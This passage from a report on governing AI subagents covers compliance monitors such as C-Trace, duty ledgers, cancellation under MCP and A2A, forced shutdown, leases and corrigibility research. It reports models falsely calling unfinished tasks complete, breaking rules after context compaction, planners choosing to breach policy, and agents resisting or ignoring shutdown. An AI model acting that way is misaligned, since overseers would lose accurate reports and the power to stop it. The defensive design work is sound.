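Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor for breaches that consist of an action. Their system, C-Trace, sits between an agent and its tools and keeps a record of the whole conversation. It labels each message and tool request with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves, then applies four rules based on the GDPR:

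- If a purpose requires consent, there must be a recorded consent before the agent processes data for it.
- The agent may use data only for purposes the policy declares.
- A tool request may contain only the kinds of data its purposes need.
- After a person's erasure request, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

C-Trace either allows an action, removes the excess data from it, or blocks it. In one example, a customer tells a shopping assistant that he agreed yesterday to receive marketing. C-Trace blocks the marketing e-mail because it accepts only consent recorded by the shop's own system.

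Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four assistants, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. Each ran on GPT-4o mini, set up to follow requests without refusing, and faced 400 hostile conversations. Without a monitor, every attempt to get around the shopping assistant's consent rule succeeded. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks single messages for personal data, still let 98% of these attempts through, because a single message does not show whether the customer consented earlier.

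With correct labels, C-Trace stopped every attack and raised no false alarms on harmless conversations. This mainly confirms that the rules work as intended, since they can be no better than the labels. When the researchers removed 10% of the data labels, up to 12% of the attacks that would otherwise have caused a breach got through, depending on the assistant and the rule. With half of the labels missing, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. A typical check took about two millionths of a second, so speed was not an obstacle.

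All four rules allow or forbid an action, and none requires the agent to do something later. The difference is clearest for erasure. C-Trace's rule is

□ (erasure(*s*) → □ ¬mentions(*s*))

where *s* is the person concerned. The deletion rule that Hublet and colleagues enforced has ◇[0,30] delete after the arrow instead. C-Trace could stop the subagent from repeating a customer's address after an erasure request, but it would not notice that the working copy was still in the workspace.

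### Duties that outlast the subagent

A subagent with 60 seconds to write a log entry may finish its task in 40. Its loop then stops running, and if it received the duty as text, that text stays in a context that no model reads again. With a longer deadline, the subagent will almost certainly finish first. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a payments agent must report a large transaction to the US authorities within 15 days, but a subagent that made the payment would have ended long before the deadline.

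The subagent can also lose the instruction while it is still working. When a context grows too long, the software replaces its older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on e-mails to outsiders. No model broke a rule that was fully visible, but after compaction the models broke the rules in 30% of cases. When the summary still contained the rule, there were no violations.

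The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software preserves, but raised violations by 33 percentage points when the rule was in a tool's output, which is where AgenticRei puts its duties. Chen tested prohibitions, so the figure may differ for duties, but an agent whose summary omits "notify the security officer" has no other reminder to do it. Reinserting the rule after every compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens, or word fragments.

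Keeping the duties in a ledger outside any model's context is more robust. Several recent designs suggest what an entry should contain. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) attaches each duty to the work rather than to one agent, and distinguishes work an agent has finished from work someone has validated. In *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), an entry names who is responsible for the duty, who may discharge it and when it is due. A postponement counts only if it names an owner, a condition and a later deadline. *TraceGrant* (2026) marks a duty as verified only if there is accepted evidence or a valid tool result. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps duties to act and duties to refrain in separate entries, so completing an approved action does not clear a ban.

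With such a ledger, a duty can return to the parent when the subagent ends. In this illustration, the first subagent crashes:

| Minute | Event | Duties still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software logs the access and opens the file in a workspace | Subagent: report by minute 10. Software: erase the workspace by minute 15 |
| 4 | The subagent crashes | Parent: report by minute 10. Software: erase the workspace by minute 15 |
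| 5 | The parent starts a replacement | Replacement: report to the parent by minute 9. Parent: report by minute 10. Software: erase the workspace by minute 15 |
| 8 | The replacement reports, and the parent checks and passes on the findings | Software: erase the workspace by minute 15 |
| 9 | The software erases the workspace and the transcripts | None |

The parent can take over a duty only if it has the access needed to perform it, which is the condition Irwin and colleagues set for an accountable state. The parent may also end early. The last name on the list should therefore be a person or team at the insurer.

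### When a subagent delegates again

Companies have long passed personal data down chains like this, and Article 28 of the GDPR regulates how they do it. A controller decides why and how to use the data, a processor handles it on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor does part of the processor's work. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Processor (Article 4(8) GDPR)* that the processor needs the controller's consent before bringing in a sub-processor, and must bind the sub-processor to the same data protection obligations. If the sub-processor fails, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

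In law, a subagent is not a sub-processor; the company that runs it may be one. The rules can still serve as a model for software:

| Between companies | Between agents |
|---|---|
| A sub-processor needs the controller's consent | The software starts a further subagent only if the original task allows it |
| The sub-processor accepts the same obligations | The software copies the relevant duties into the ledger for the new subagent |
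| The first processor remains liable | The parent's own duty stays open until it has accepted evidence from below |
| The processor returns or deletes the data when the service ends | The software erases each workspace when its subagent ends |

Deadlines must get shorter at each level of delegation. If the parent has 60 minutes to confirm that all copies are gone, and each level needs 10 minutes to check the one below, a subagent gets 50 minutes and its own subagent gets 40. If they all had the same deadline, the lowest subagent could finish on time and still make the agents above it late.

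A parent agent should be particularly careful about telling a subagent that another system is handling the rest of a task. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models wrongly reported unfinished tasks as complete 6.2% of the time. When the researchers took away a tool the models needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%, although the tasks were no closer to completion. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the handover.

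Checking every link in a chain of companies takes a lot of work. In an opinion republished on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian regulator's website, the EDPB accepts that a controller need not systematically ask for the contracts with sub-processors, and should decide case by case whether it needs to see them. For subagents, the check takes so little work that the software can run it every time, looking for the ledger entry before it opens the file and refusing access if there is none.

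Copying a duty into a contract does not ensure that anyone performs it. The music service Deezer hired Mobius Solutions for personalised advertising. According to MLex's *Deezer subcontractor handed €1m French GDPR fine for data processing failings* (2025), Mobius kept the data of more than 46 million users after the contract ended and made unauthorised copies. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, also found that the company had kept no record of its processing, which the GDPR requires of processors as well as controllers. An agent's ledger would supply such a record, provided the software writes it and the agents cannot change it.

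### What a penalty can mean for an agent

The CNIL fined Mobius €1 million, about 2 cents per user, based on the seriousness of the breaches, the number of people affected and the company's turnover. A subagent has no turnover, and threatening to exclude it from later tasks would have no effect because it ends with its task. The next subagent may run on the same model with no memory of what the last one did.

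An operator could write a penalty into the subagent's instructions, but that only adds a sentence to its context, and the operator would have to test whether the sentence changes the model's behaviour. An agent that did weigh penalties might also decide to accept one. Joshi and colleagues mention AOPL-P, a policy language for planning programs that compares the penalty for a breach with the value of the goal. When the stakes are high, such a program can deliberately choose a plan that breaks the policy.

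A penalty has more effect on whoever runs the agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The principal is responsible while their mandate is in force, and otherwise the owner is. This is a theoretical proposal, not current law. In the insurer's case, the parent agent is only the delegator, and the insurer is both principal and owner. If the insurer rents the agents from a vendor, different parties hold those two roles, and their contract should settle who pays for a missed duty.

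The operator can respond to a penalty because it has money to lose and can change the software. Its gain from a breach is mostly the money it saves by not building a ledger or checking reports. The condition *pF* > *g* then applies to the operator as it did to agency B, with that saving as *g*.

Inside the company, reputation can still be useful for choosing agents rather than deterring them. The insurer can record how often each set-up misses a duty and keep sensitive files away from the worst ones. It can also run hundreds of trials before giving an agent a real file, which it could not do with a human contractor. But 100 trials without a miss are not conclusive, because a set-up that misses 3% of its duties would still pass all 100 about one time in 20.

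The harder problem is deciding what to rate. In Chen's tests, the model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. If an insurer rated GLM-5.1 alone, it would credit or blame that model for the effect of the summaries. The insurer should rate the whole set-up, including the model that writes the summaries, and start a new record when any part changes.

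Budgets limit the damage without relying on the agent's attitude to loss. The software can cap how many files a subagent opens, how many messages it sends or how much money it spends, and refuse further requests once the cap is reached. *TraceGrant* keeps the remaining budgets outside the model. A cap is a permission, so the software can enforce it in advance. However, a subagent could avoid the cap by starting helpers with their own budgets, so each helper's budget should come out of the subagent's.

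A cap can also cause the breach it was meant to limit. If the subagent uses its last permitted tool request to read another letter, it has none left to send its report. The software should reserve enough of the budget to fulfil every open duty before it allows any other request.

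## Shutting down subagents on request

Suppose the customer withdraws the complaint while the insurer's agents are still working on it. The reader, the subagent that reads the file, has found letters in Polish and passed them to a translator, an agent that another company runs on its own servers. Some of the letters are handwritten, so the translator has started a third agent, a transcriber, to type them out. The translator and the transcriber both fetch the letters from the insurer's file server. The insurer now wants all three agents to stop.

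An agent with a duty to stop when asked has to receive the request, stop within a time limit, and pass the request on to any agents it has started. If the reader stops without telling the translator, the other two agents will keep reading the customer's letters even though nobody wants the results.

The word "stop" also needs a definition, because an agent that sends no more messages may still be running. The insurer could define it as making no more language model calls or tool requests and leaving no program running. It can check all of this on its own machines. For an agent at the translation company, the insurer can see only the messages it receives and the requests that reach its file server.

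### What a cancel message requires

Two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), define cancel messages for agents. MCP connects agents to tools and data, and A2A lets agents from different vendors give each other tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both, reports that version 1.0 of A2A became final in March 2026. In both standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a rule that developers may depart from only for good reason, and "may" marks an option.

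The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets out the basic MCP rules. The client, which made the request, can cancel it by sending a notice with the request's number. The server, which is doing the work, should then stop, free the resources it was using and send no result. It may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. If the two communicate over the web and the client disconnects, the server "must" treat this as a cancellation, but stopping the work is still only something it "should" do.

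Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long jobs, the server replies with a task number that the client uses to check on the task. When the client sends a cancel request, the server must acknowledge it but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". An earlier, experimental rule was stricter. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, a page for programmers, the receiver should try to stop the work and must mark the task as cancelled, so a task could be labelled "cancelled" while the work continued.

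The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a similar operation. The receiver tries to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but success is not guaranteed.

| On a cancel message, the receiver | MCP, ordinary request | MCP, long-running task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| must | treat a dropped web connection as a cancellation | acknowledge the message | attempt to cancel, and return the task's state or an error |
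| should | stop, free resources and send no result | return an error if it does not know the task | give useful information with any error |
| may | ignore the message if it does not know the request, has finished or cannot cancel | decide whether and when to stop | reply that it cannot cancel the task |

Neither MCP's cancellation rules nor A2A's definition of its cancel operation requires the receiver to pass a cancellation on. If the insurer wants the translator to cancel the transcriber's work, it has to require that in its contract with the translation company.

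Such loose rules make sense because a cancel message can arrive after the work is done, and some work, such as a bank transfer, cannot stop halfway. Ready-made software for the protocol also relies on tools to stop themselves. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for the Ruby programming language explains that the software does not forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check whether a cancellation has arrived, and then exit. If its programmer left out the check, the tool will run to the end.

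After a parent cancels an ordinary MCP request, it cannot tell from silence whether the server has stopped, because a server that is still working also sends no result. With a long-running task, the parent can keep checking until the task reaches a final state, although the extension allows it to forget the task as soon as it has sent the cancel request. If the final state is "completed", the work finished before the cancellation took effect, and the parent has to deal with whatever the task changed. Under A2A, a second cancel request has the same effect as the first, so a parent that is unsure whether its message arrived can safely repeat it. A "task not found" reply could mean that the server cancelled the task and deleted its record, or that the parent sent the wrong task ID, so it does not confirm that the work has stopped.

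The standards also differ on what happens if the parent crashes. With an ordinary MCP request over the web, the connection drops, so the request counts as cancelled. An A2A task doesn't depend on any one connection, so the translator would keep working after the crash. A replacement parent could find the task with A2A's command for listing tasks. MCP's extension has no such command, so a parent should store its task numbers where a replacement can find them.

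### Ending a process by force

On its own machines, the insurer can shut down the reader without its cooperation. Linux and similar operating systems have two signals for ending a process, which is a running program. SIGTERM is a request to exit, which the program can ignore or follow after saving its work. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the process, and the program cannot ignore it or save anything first.

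With SIGKILL, the insurer can cause the reader to stop, so the clock-tick argument, which concerns monitors that can only refuse actions, does not apply. To make sure that the reader stops within 30 seconds, the insurer's software can send SIGTERM immediately and SIGKILL after 25 seconds if the process is still there. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, works in this way and by default waits 30 seconds between the two signals. (Even SIGKILL can be late if the process is waiting for a faulty disk, because the process may not end until the disk responds.)

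The signals act on the program that runs the agent's loop. The language model usually runs on its supplier's servers, which may still finish the reply they were generating. But without the loop, no software will carry out any tool requests in that reply.

SIGKILL ends one process, but programs it started can keep running. The insurer should therefore run the reader in a *container*, an enclosed environment whose processes the operating system can end together. Ending the container stops the reader's local helpers without relying on the reader to pass on the request.

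These signals cannot reach the translator because it runs on another company's servers. The insurer can send a cancel message, and its contract can require the company to use SIGKILL when an agent does not stop in time, but the insurer cannot see whether the company did so.

### Permissions that expire

The insurer can give the translator access to the letters for 60 seconds at a time, rather than until further notice, and renew it for as long as the work should continue. To end the access, the insurer stops renewing it, and the file server refuses any requests for letters after the current 60 seconds run out. This replaces part of the translator's duty to stop with a permission, which the insurer can enforce on its own machine.

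Lost messages also matter less when access has to be renewed. If a cancel message gets lost, the translator goes on working, whereas a lost renewal may end its access too early, which is inconvenient but does not leave it with access it should no longer have.

A permission of this kind is a *lease*. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for a network in which workstations kept copies of files from a central server, to prevent a workstation from using an old copy after someone had changed the original. The server gave each workstation a lease on the file for, say, 10 seconds, and during that time nobody could change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation had crashed or lost its connection, the server waited until the lease ended and then allowed the change. If the server crashed and lost its list of leaseholders, it could wait for the length of the longest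 lease it had granted before allowing changes.

Likewise, once 60 seconds have passed since the last renewal, the insurer knows that the translator has no valid lease, even if the insurer cannot reach the translation company.

In the 1989 design, each workstation checked its own lease before it used its copy. Gray and Cheriton assumed that machines might crash but would not misbehave in certain other ways, such as having a faulty clock. This design does not suit an agent that might not comply, so the file server has to check the agent's lease, using the server's clock.

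The agent still needs to know roughly when its lease ends, so that it does not start work it cannot finish. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time that the holder can rely on as

*t*_c = max(0, *t*_s − (*m*_prop + 2*m*_proc) − ε)

where *t*_s is the length of the lease at the server, *m*_prop the time a message takes to travel, *m*_proc the time a machine takes to send or receive it, and ε an allowance for differences between the clocks. With a 60-second lease, a travel time of 0.1 seconds, a processing time of 0.05 seconds and an allowance of 1 second, the agent can rely on 58.8 seconds.

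Shorter leases end access sooner but need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton estimated that 10-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep cached files consistent by 90%, compared with checking with the server at every use. The server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have saved little. They based these figures on a record of one workstation rebuilding a program, which is a poor guide to how often agents use files.

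Tolerating lost messages may matter more to the insurer than limiting traffic. If it renews each 60-second lease every 15 seconds, the translator can miss two renewals in a row without interruption. Once the insurer stops renewing, the translator keeps access for another 45 to 60 seconds. With 300 agents, the insurer would send 20 renewals a second, which is a small load for a modern server.

### Leases at three levels

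The delay can be much longer if agents renew each other's leases. Suppose the parent renews the reader's lease, the reader renews the translator's, and the translator renews the transcriber's. Each renewal lasts 60 seconds, and an agent may renew the next agent's lease while its own is valid. At second 0, the parent renews the reader's lease for the last time.

| Agent | Latest possible renewal | Lease ends | Lease ends if it may not outlast the one above |
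|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Second 0 | Second 60 | Second 60 |
| Translator | Just before second 60 | Just before second 120 | Second 60 at the latest |
| Transcriber | Just before second 120 | Just before second 180 | Second 60 at the latest |

Without the restriction in the last column, the transcriber can keep reading the customer's letters for almost three minutes after the parent stops renewing. In general, access can last up to *nL* after the last renewal at the top, where *n* is the number of levels and *L* is the length of a lease. This delay has no upper limit if the number of levels is unlimited.

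The file server can prevent this by limiting each renewal. When an agent renews the lease of an agent it has started, at time *t*, the server sets

new end = min(*t* + 60, end of the renewing agent's own lease)

If the reader renews the translator's lease at second 50, the new lease therefore ends at second 60, not second 110. All access ends within 60 seconds of the last renewal at the top, however many levels there are.

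This rule makes the lower agents more sensitive to lost messages. Suppose each agent sends a renewal every 15 seconds, but at different moments. When the reader renews the translator's lease, the reader's own lease may have only 45 seconds left, so the translator gets 45 seconds instead of 60. The transcriber may get only 30. In the worst case, the reader can miss two renewals in a row without losing its lease, the translator can miss one, and the transcriber can't miss any. The insurer can avoid most of this by having each agent pass on a renewal as soon as its own arrives, so that all three leases have nearly 60 seconds to run.

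### Delegation with a time limit and a depth limit

Another way to stop lower agents from keeping access too long is to check the whole delegation chain at every request. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe an authorisation system that does this. It stores each delegation as a link between two parties, and a link can have conditions such as an expiry time.

In their example, a developer, Alice, lets a planning agent act for her until a set time, and the planning agent lets a second agent read design documents. When the second agent requests a document, the system checks that an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may see the document, and that the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. If Alice's delegation to the planning agent has expired, the system refuses the request, even if the planning agent's delegation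 to the second agent has another hour left.

If the insurer can reach such a system, it can delete the reader's link immediately, and the next request by any of the three agents will fail. The expiry time is for cases in which nobody deletes the link, for instance because the parent has crashed.

An agent can have more than one chain of delegation. If another of the insurer's employees has also delegated work to the translator, the translator may keep its access to the same letters through that employee. After a shutdown, the insurer should therefore check which agents can still open the file, a query that Ibrahim and Li's design supports.

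Ibrahim and Li also define a limit on depth, *K*. With *K* = 0 an agent may not delegate, and with *K* = 1 it may delegate once, to an agent that may not delegate further. They leave this limit out of their core design but explain how to add it for small values of *K*. If the insurer had given the reader *K* = 1, the reader could have engaged the translator, but the translator could not have given the transcriber access to the letters. A depth limit also bounds the delay in systems where each agent's lease can outlast the one above it.

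The system provably never grants an agent access unless a person has the permission, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and a session is active. The proof applies only to requests that pass through a checkpoint connected to the system. In tests on artificial data with up to 786,000 relations, half of all checks took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. The test chains had at most three links, so these results do not show how the system would perform with longer chains.

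### What continues after a lease ends

An expired lease ends access only at resources that check it. Several things can continue afterwards:

| What continues | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation elsewhere | The translator works on letters it has already fetched | The translation company |
| An open connection | A download that began at second 59 continues because the file server checks the lease only at the start | The insurer, by closing connections when leases end |
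| Access with other credentials | The reader has a separate password for an outside database | Whoever runs the database |
| An effect already under way | A bank has accepted a payment order | The bank, if it has not yet paid |

The insurer can reduce some of these risks in advance by keeping passwords in its own software and having that software make requests on the reader's behalf. The reader then never holds a password that works without a lease. Ibrahim and Li point out that the contents of an OAuth token, a common kind of digital access pass, don't change after a service issues it. If a service checks only the token, a token that is valid for an hour would make a 60-second lease almost pointless.

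For actions with delayed effects, the insurer can use a queue that checks the lease a second time. If the reader schedules a letter to the customer for the next morning, the queue should check whether the reader's task is still active before sending the letter. The lease will normally have ended by then, so the queue has to distinguish a task that finished properly from one that somebody stopped.

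MCP's long-running tasks have a "time to live", but it does not work like a lease. When this time is up, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but it has no duty to stop the work. The server can also change the time to live while the task is running.

Leases also have a drawback. If the insurer's network fails for two minutes, every agent that depends on renewals loses access, including those that nobody wanted to stop. This would delay the complaint. For an agent that adjusts the cooling in a data centre, losing access could do more damage than continuing, so its lease should be longer, or a simple control program should take over when the lease ends.

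### Time to clean up

An agent stopped by SIGKILL or an expired lease may have corrected a customer's address in one database but not in another, or left a file locked so that nobody else can open it. It also can't report what it has done. A grace period gives it time to finish the correction, unlock the file and send its report.

However, a grace period leaves an agent running after someone has decided to stop it. Another 20 seconds do no harm if the customer has withdrawn the complaint, but if the reader is e-mailing customer data to the wrong address, it can send more in that time.

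The insurer can limit the damage by restricting what its agents can do during the grace period. Its software can block new work but still let agents report, release locks and finish changes they have already begun. The software can also do much of the cleanup itself. When the reader groups its database changes into a *transaction*, the database will undo all of them if the reader stops before the end. Unfinished duties return to the parent through the ledger.

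For a routine shutdown of the three agents, the insurer could use this schedule:

| Second | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The insurer's software refuses new subagents and new work, stops renewing leases, and sends cancel messages to the reader and the translator |
| 10 | The transcriber's report to the translator is due |
| 15 | The translator's report to the reader is due |
| 20 | The reader's report to the parent is due, and the software sends the reader SIGTERM |
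| 25 | The software sends SIGKILL to everything still running in the reader's container |
| 60 | The last leases have expired |

The software must refuse new subagents before it stops any agent. Otherwise, the reader could mistake the translator's shutdown for a crash and start a replacement. The software also contacts the translator directly, so this message does not depend on the reader. Only the translator can cancel the transcriber's task, but if it fails, the transcriber still loses access to the letters by second 60.

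In an emergency, the insurer should skip the grace period and immediately send SIGKILL to the reader and revoke all access. It may then have to repair a half-finished change by hand. It should also keep the reader's transcript and workspace for an investigation, which can conflict with the duty to erase them. The insurer should decide in advance who can suspend the erasure, who can see the material and when somebody must delete it.

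A grace period that is too short can be worse than none, because SIGKILL may interrupt the clean-up. The insurer can measure how long its agents take to clean up in ordinary runs and set a somewhat longer grace period.

### Agents that accept shutdown

Signals and leases work only on systems that the insurer controls. A different approach is to build agents that accept shutdown wherever they run. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied what such an agent would have to want. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set out these conditions:

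- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not try to get someone to press the button.
- Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth condition is close to the duty to pass a stop request on to subagents. It proved difficult to meet.

One proposal that Soares and colleagues examined adds a correction to the agent's goal. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it can finish its task and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers add 8 to the value of being shut down, both outcomes are worth 10, and the agent has no reason to prevent or encourage a press. But it also loses nothing if the button breaks, so it has no reason to repair it or to make sure that its subagents respond to one.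 Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they considered met all their conditions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested making the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, and only the person knows which. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0, and if it switches itself off, the value is also 0. If it lets the person decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which gives an expected value of

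½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The agent therefore does best by leaving the off switch to the person. It has less reason to do so when it is more certain of the action's value or expects the person to make mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that the agent can have no reason to do so if its designers gave it a wrong model of what people want.

Later work looks for agents whose acceptance of shutdown does not depend on such uncertainty. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often have a reason to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs, but still prefer to do well in a run of any given length. He and his colleagues tested a reward scheme for this on simple agents in small simulated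 worlds, a much simpler setting than that of a language model with access to customer files.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent several separate goals in a strict order, with deference to people and keeping the off switch accessible ranked above the task. He proves a limit on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned its goals accurately enough, and the proof extends to agents that create other agents. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever commit such a violation.

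Developers of language models already train for this disposition without such proofs. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models gives high priority to not undermining legitimate attempts to correct or shut down a model. The model may still express disagreement. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some language models did not reliably comply with instructions to allow shutdown, and compliance varied with the model and the wording of the instructions.

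A disposition to accept shutdown could help where the insurer has no control, such as on the translation company's servers. An agent with this disposition would stop work on letters it had already fetched and tell its own subagents to do the same, which a lease on the insurer's file server cannot make it do. But the insurer cannot inspect a disposition as it can a list of leases, and can only test how often an agent stops. As with other duties, successful trials do not rule out later failures, especially on tasks unlike those in the test.

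The insurer could ask the translation company for such results before hiring the translator, and for new ones whenever the company changes the model. Whatever the results, the insurer should keep the leases on its own file server, because they need few resources and work even if the translator does not stop.
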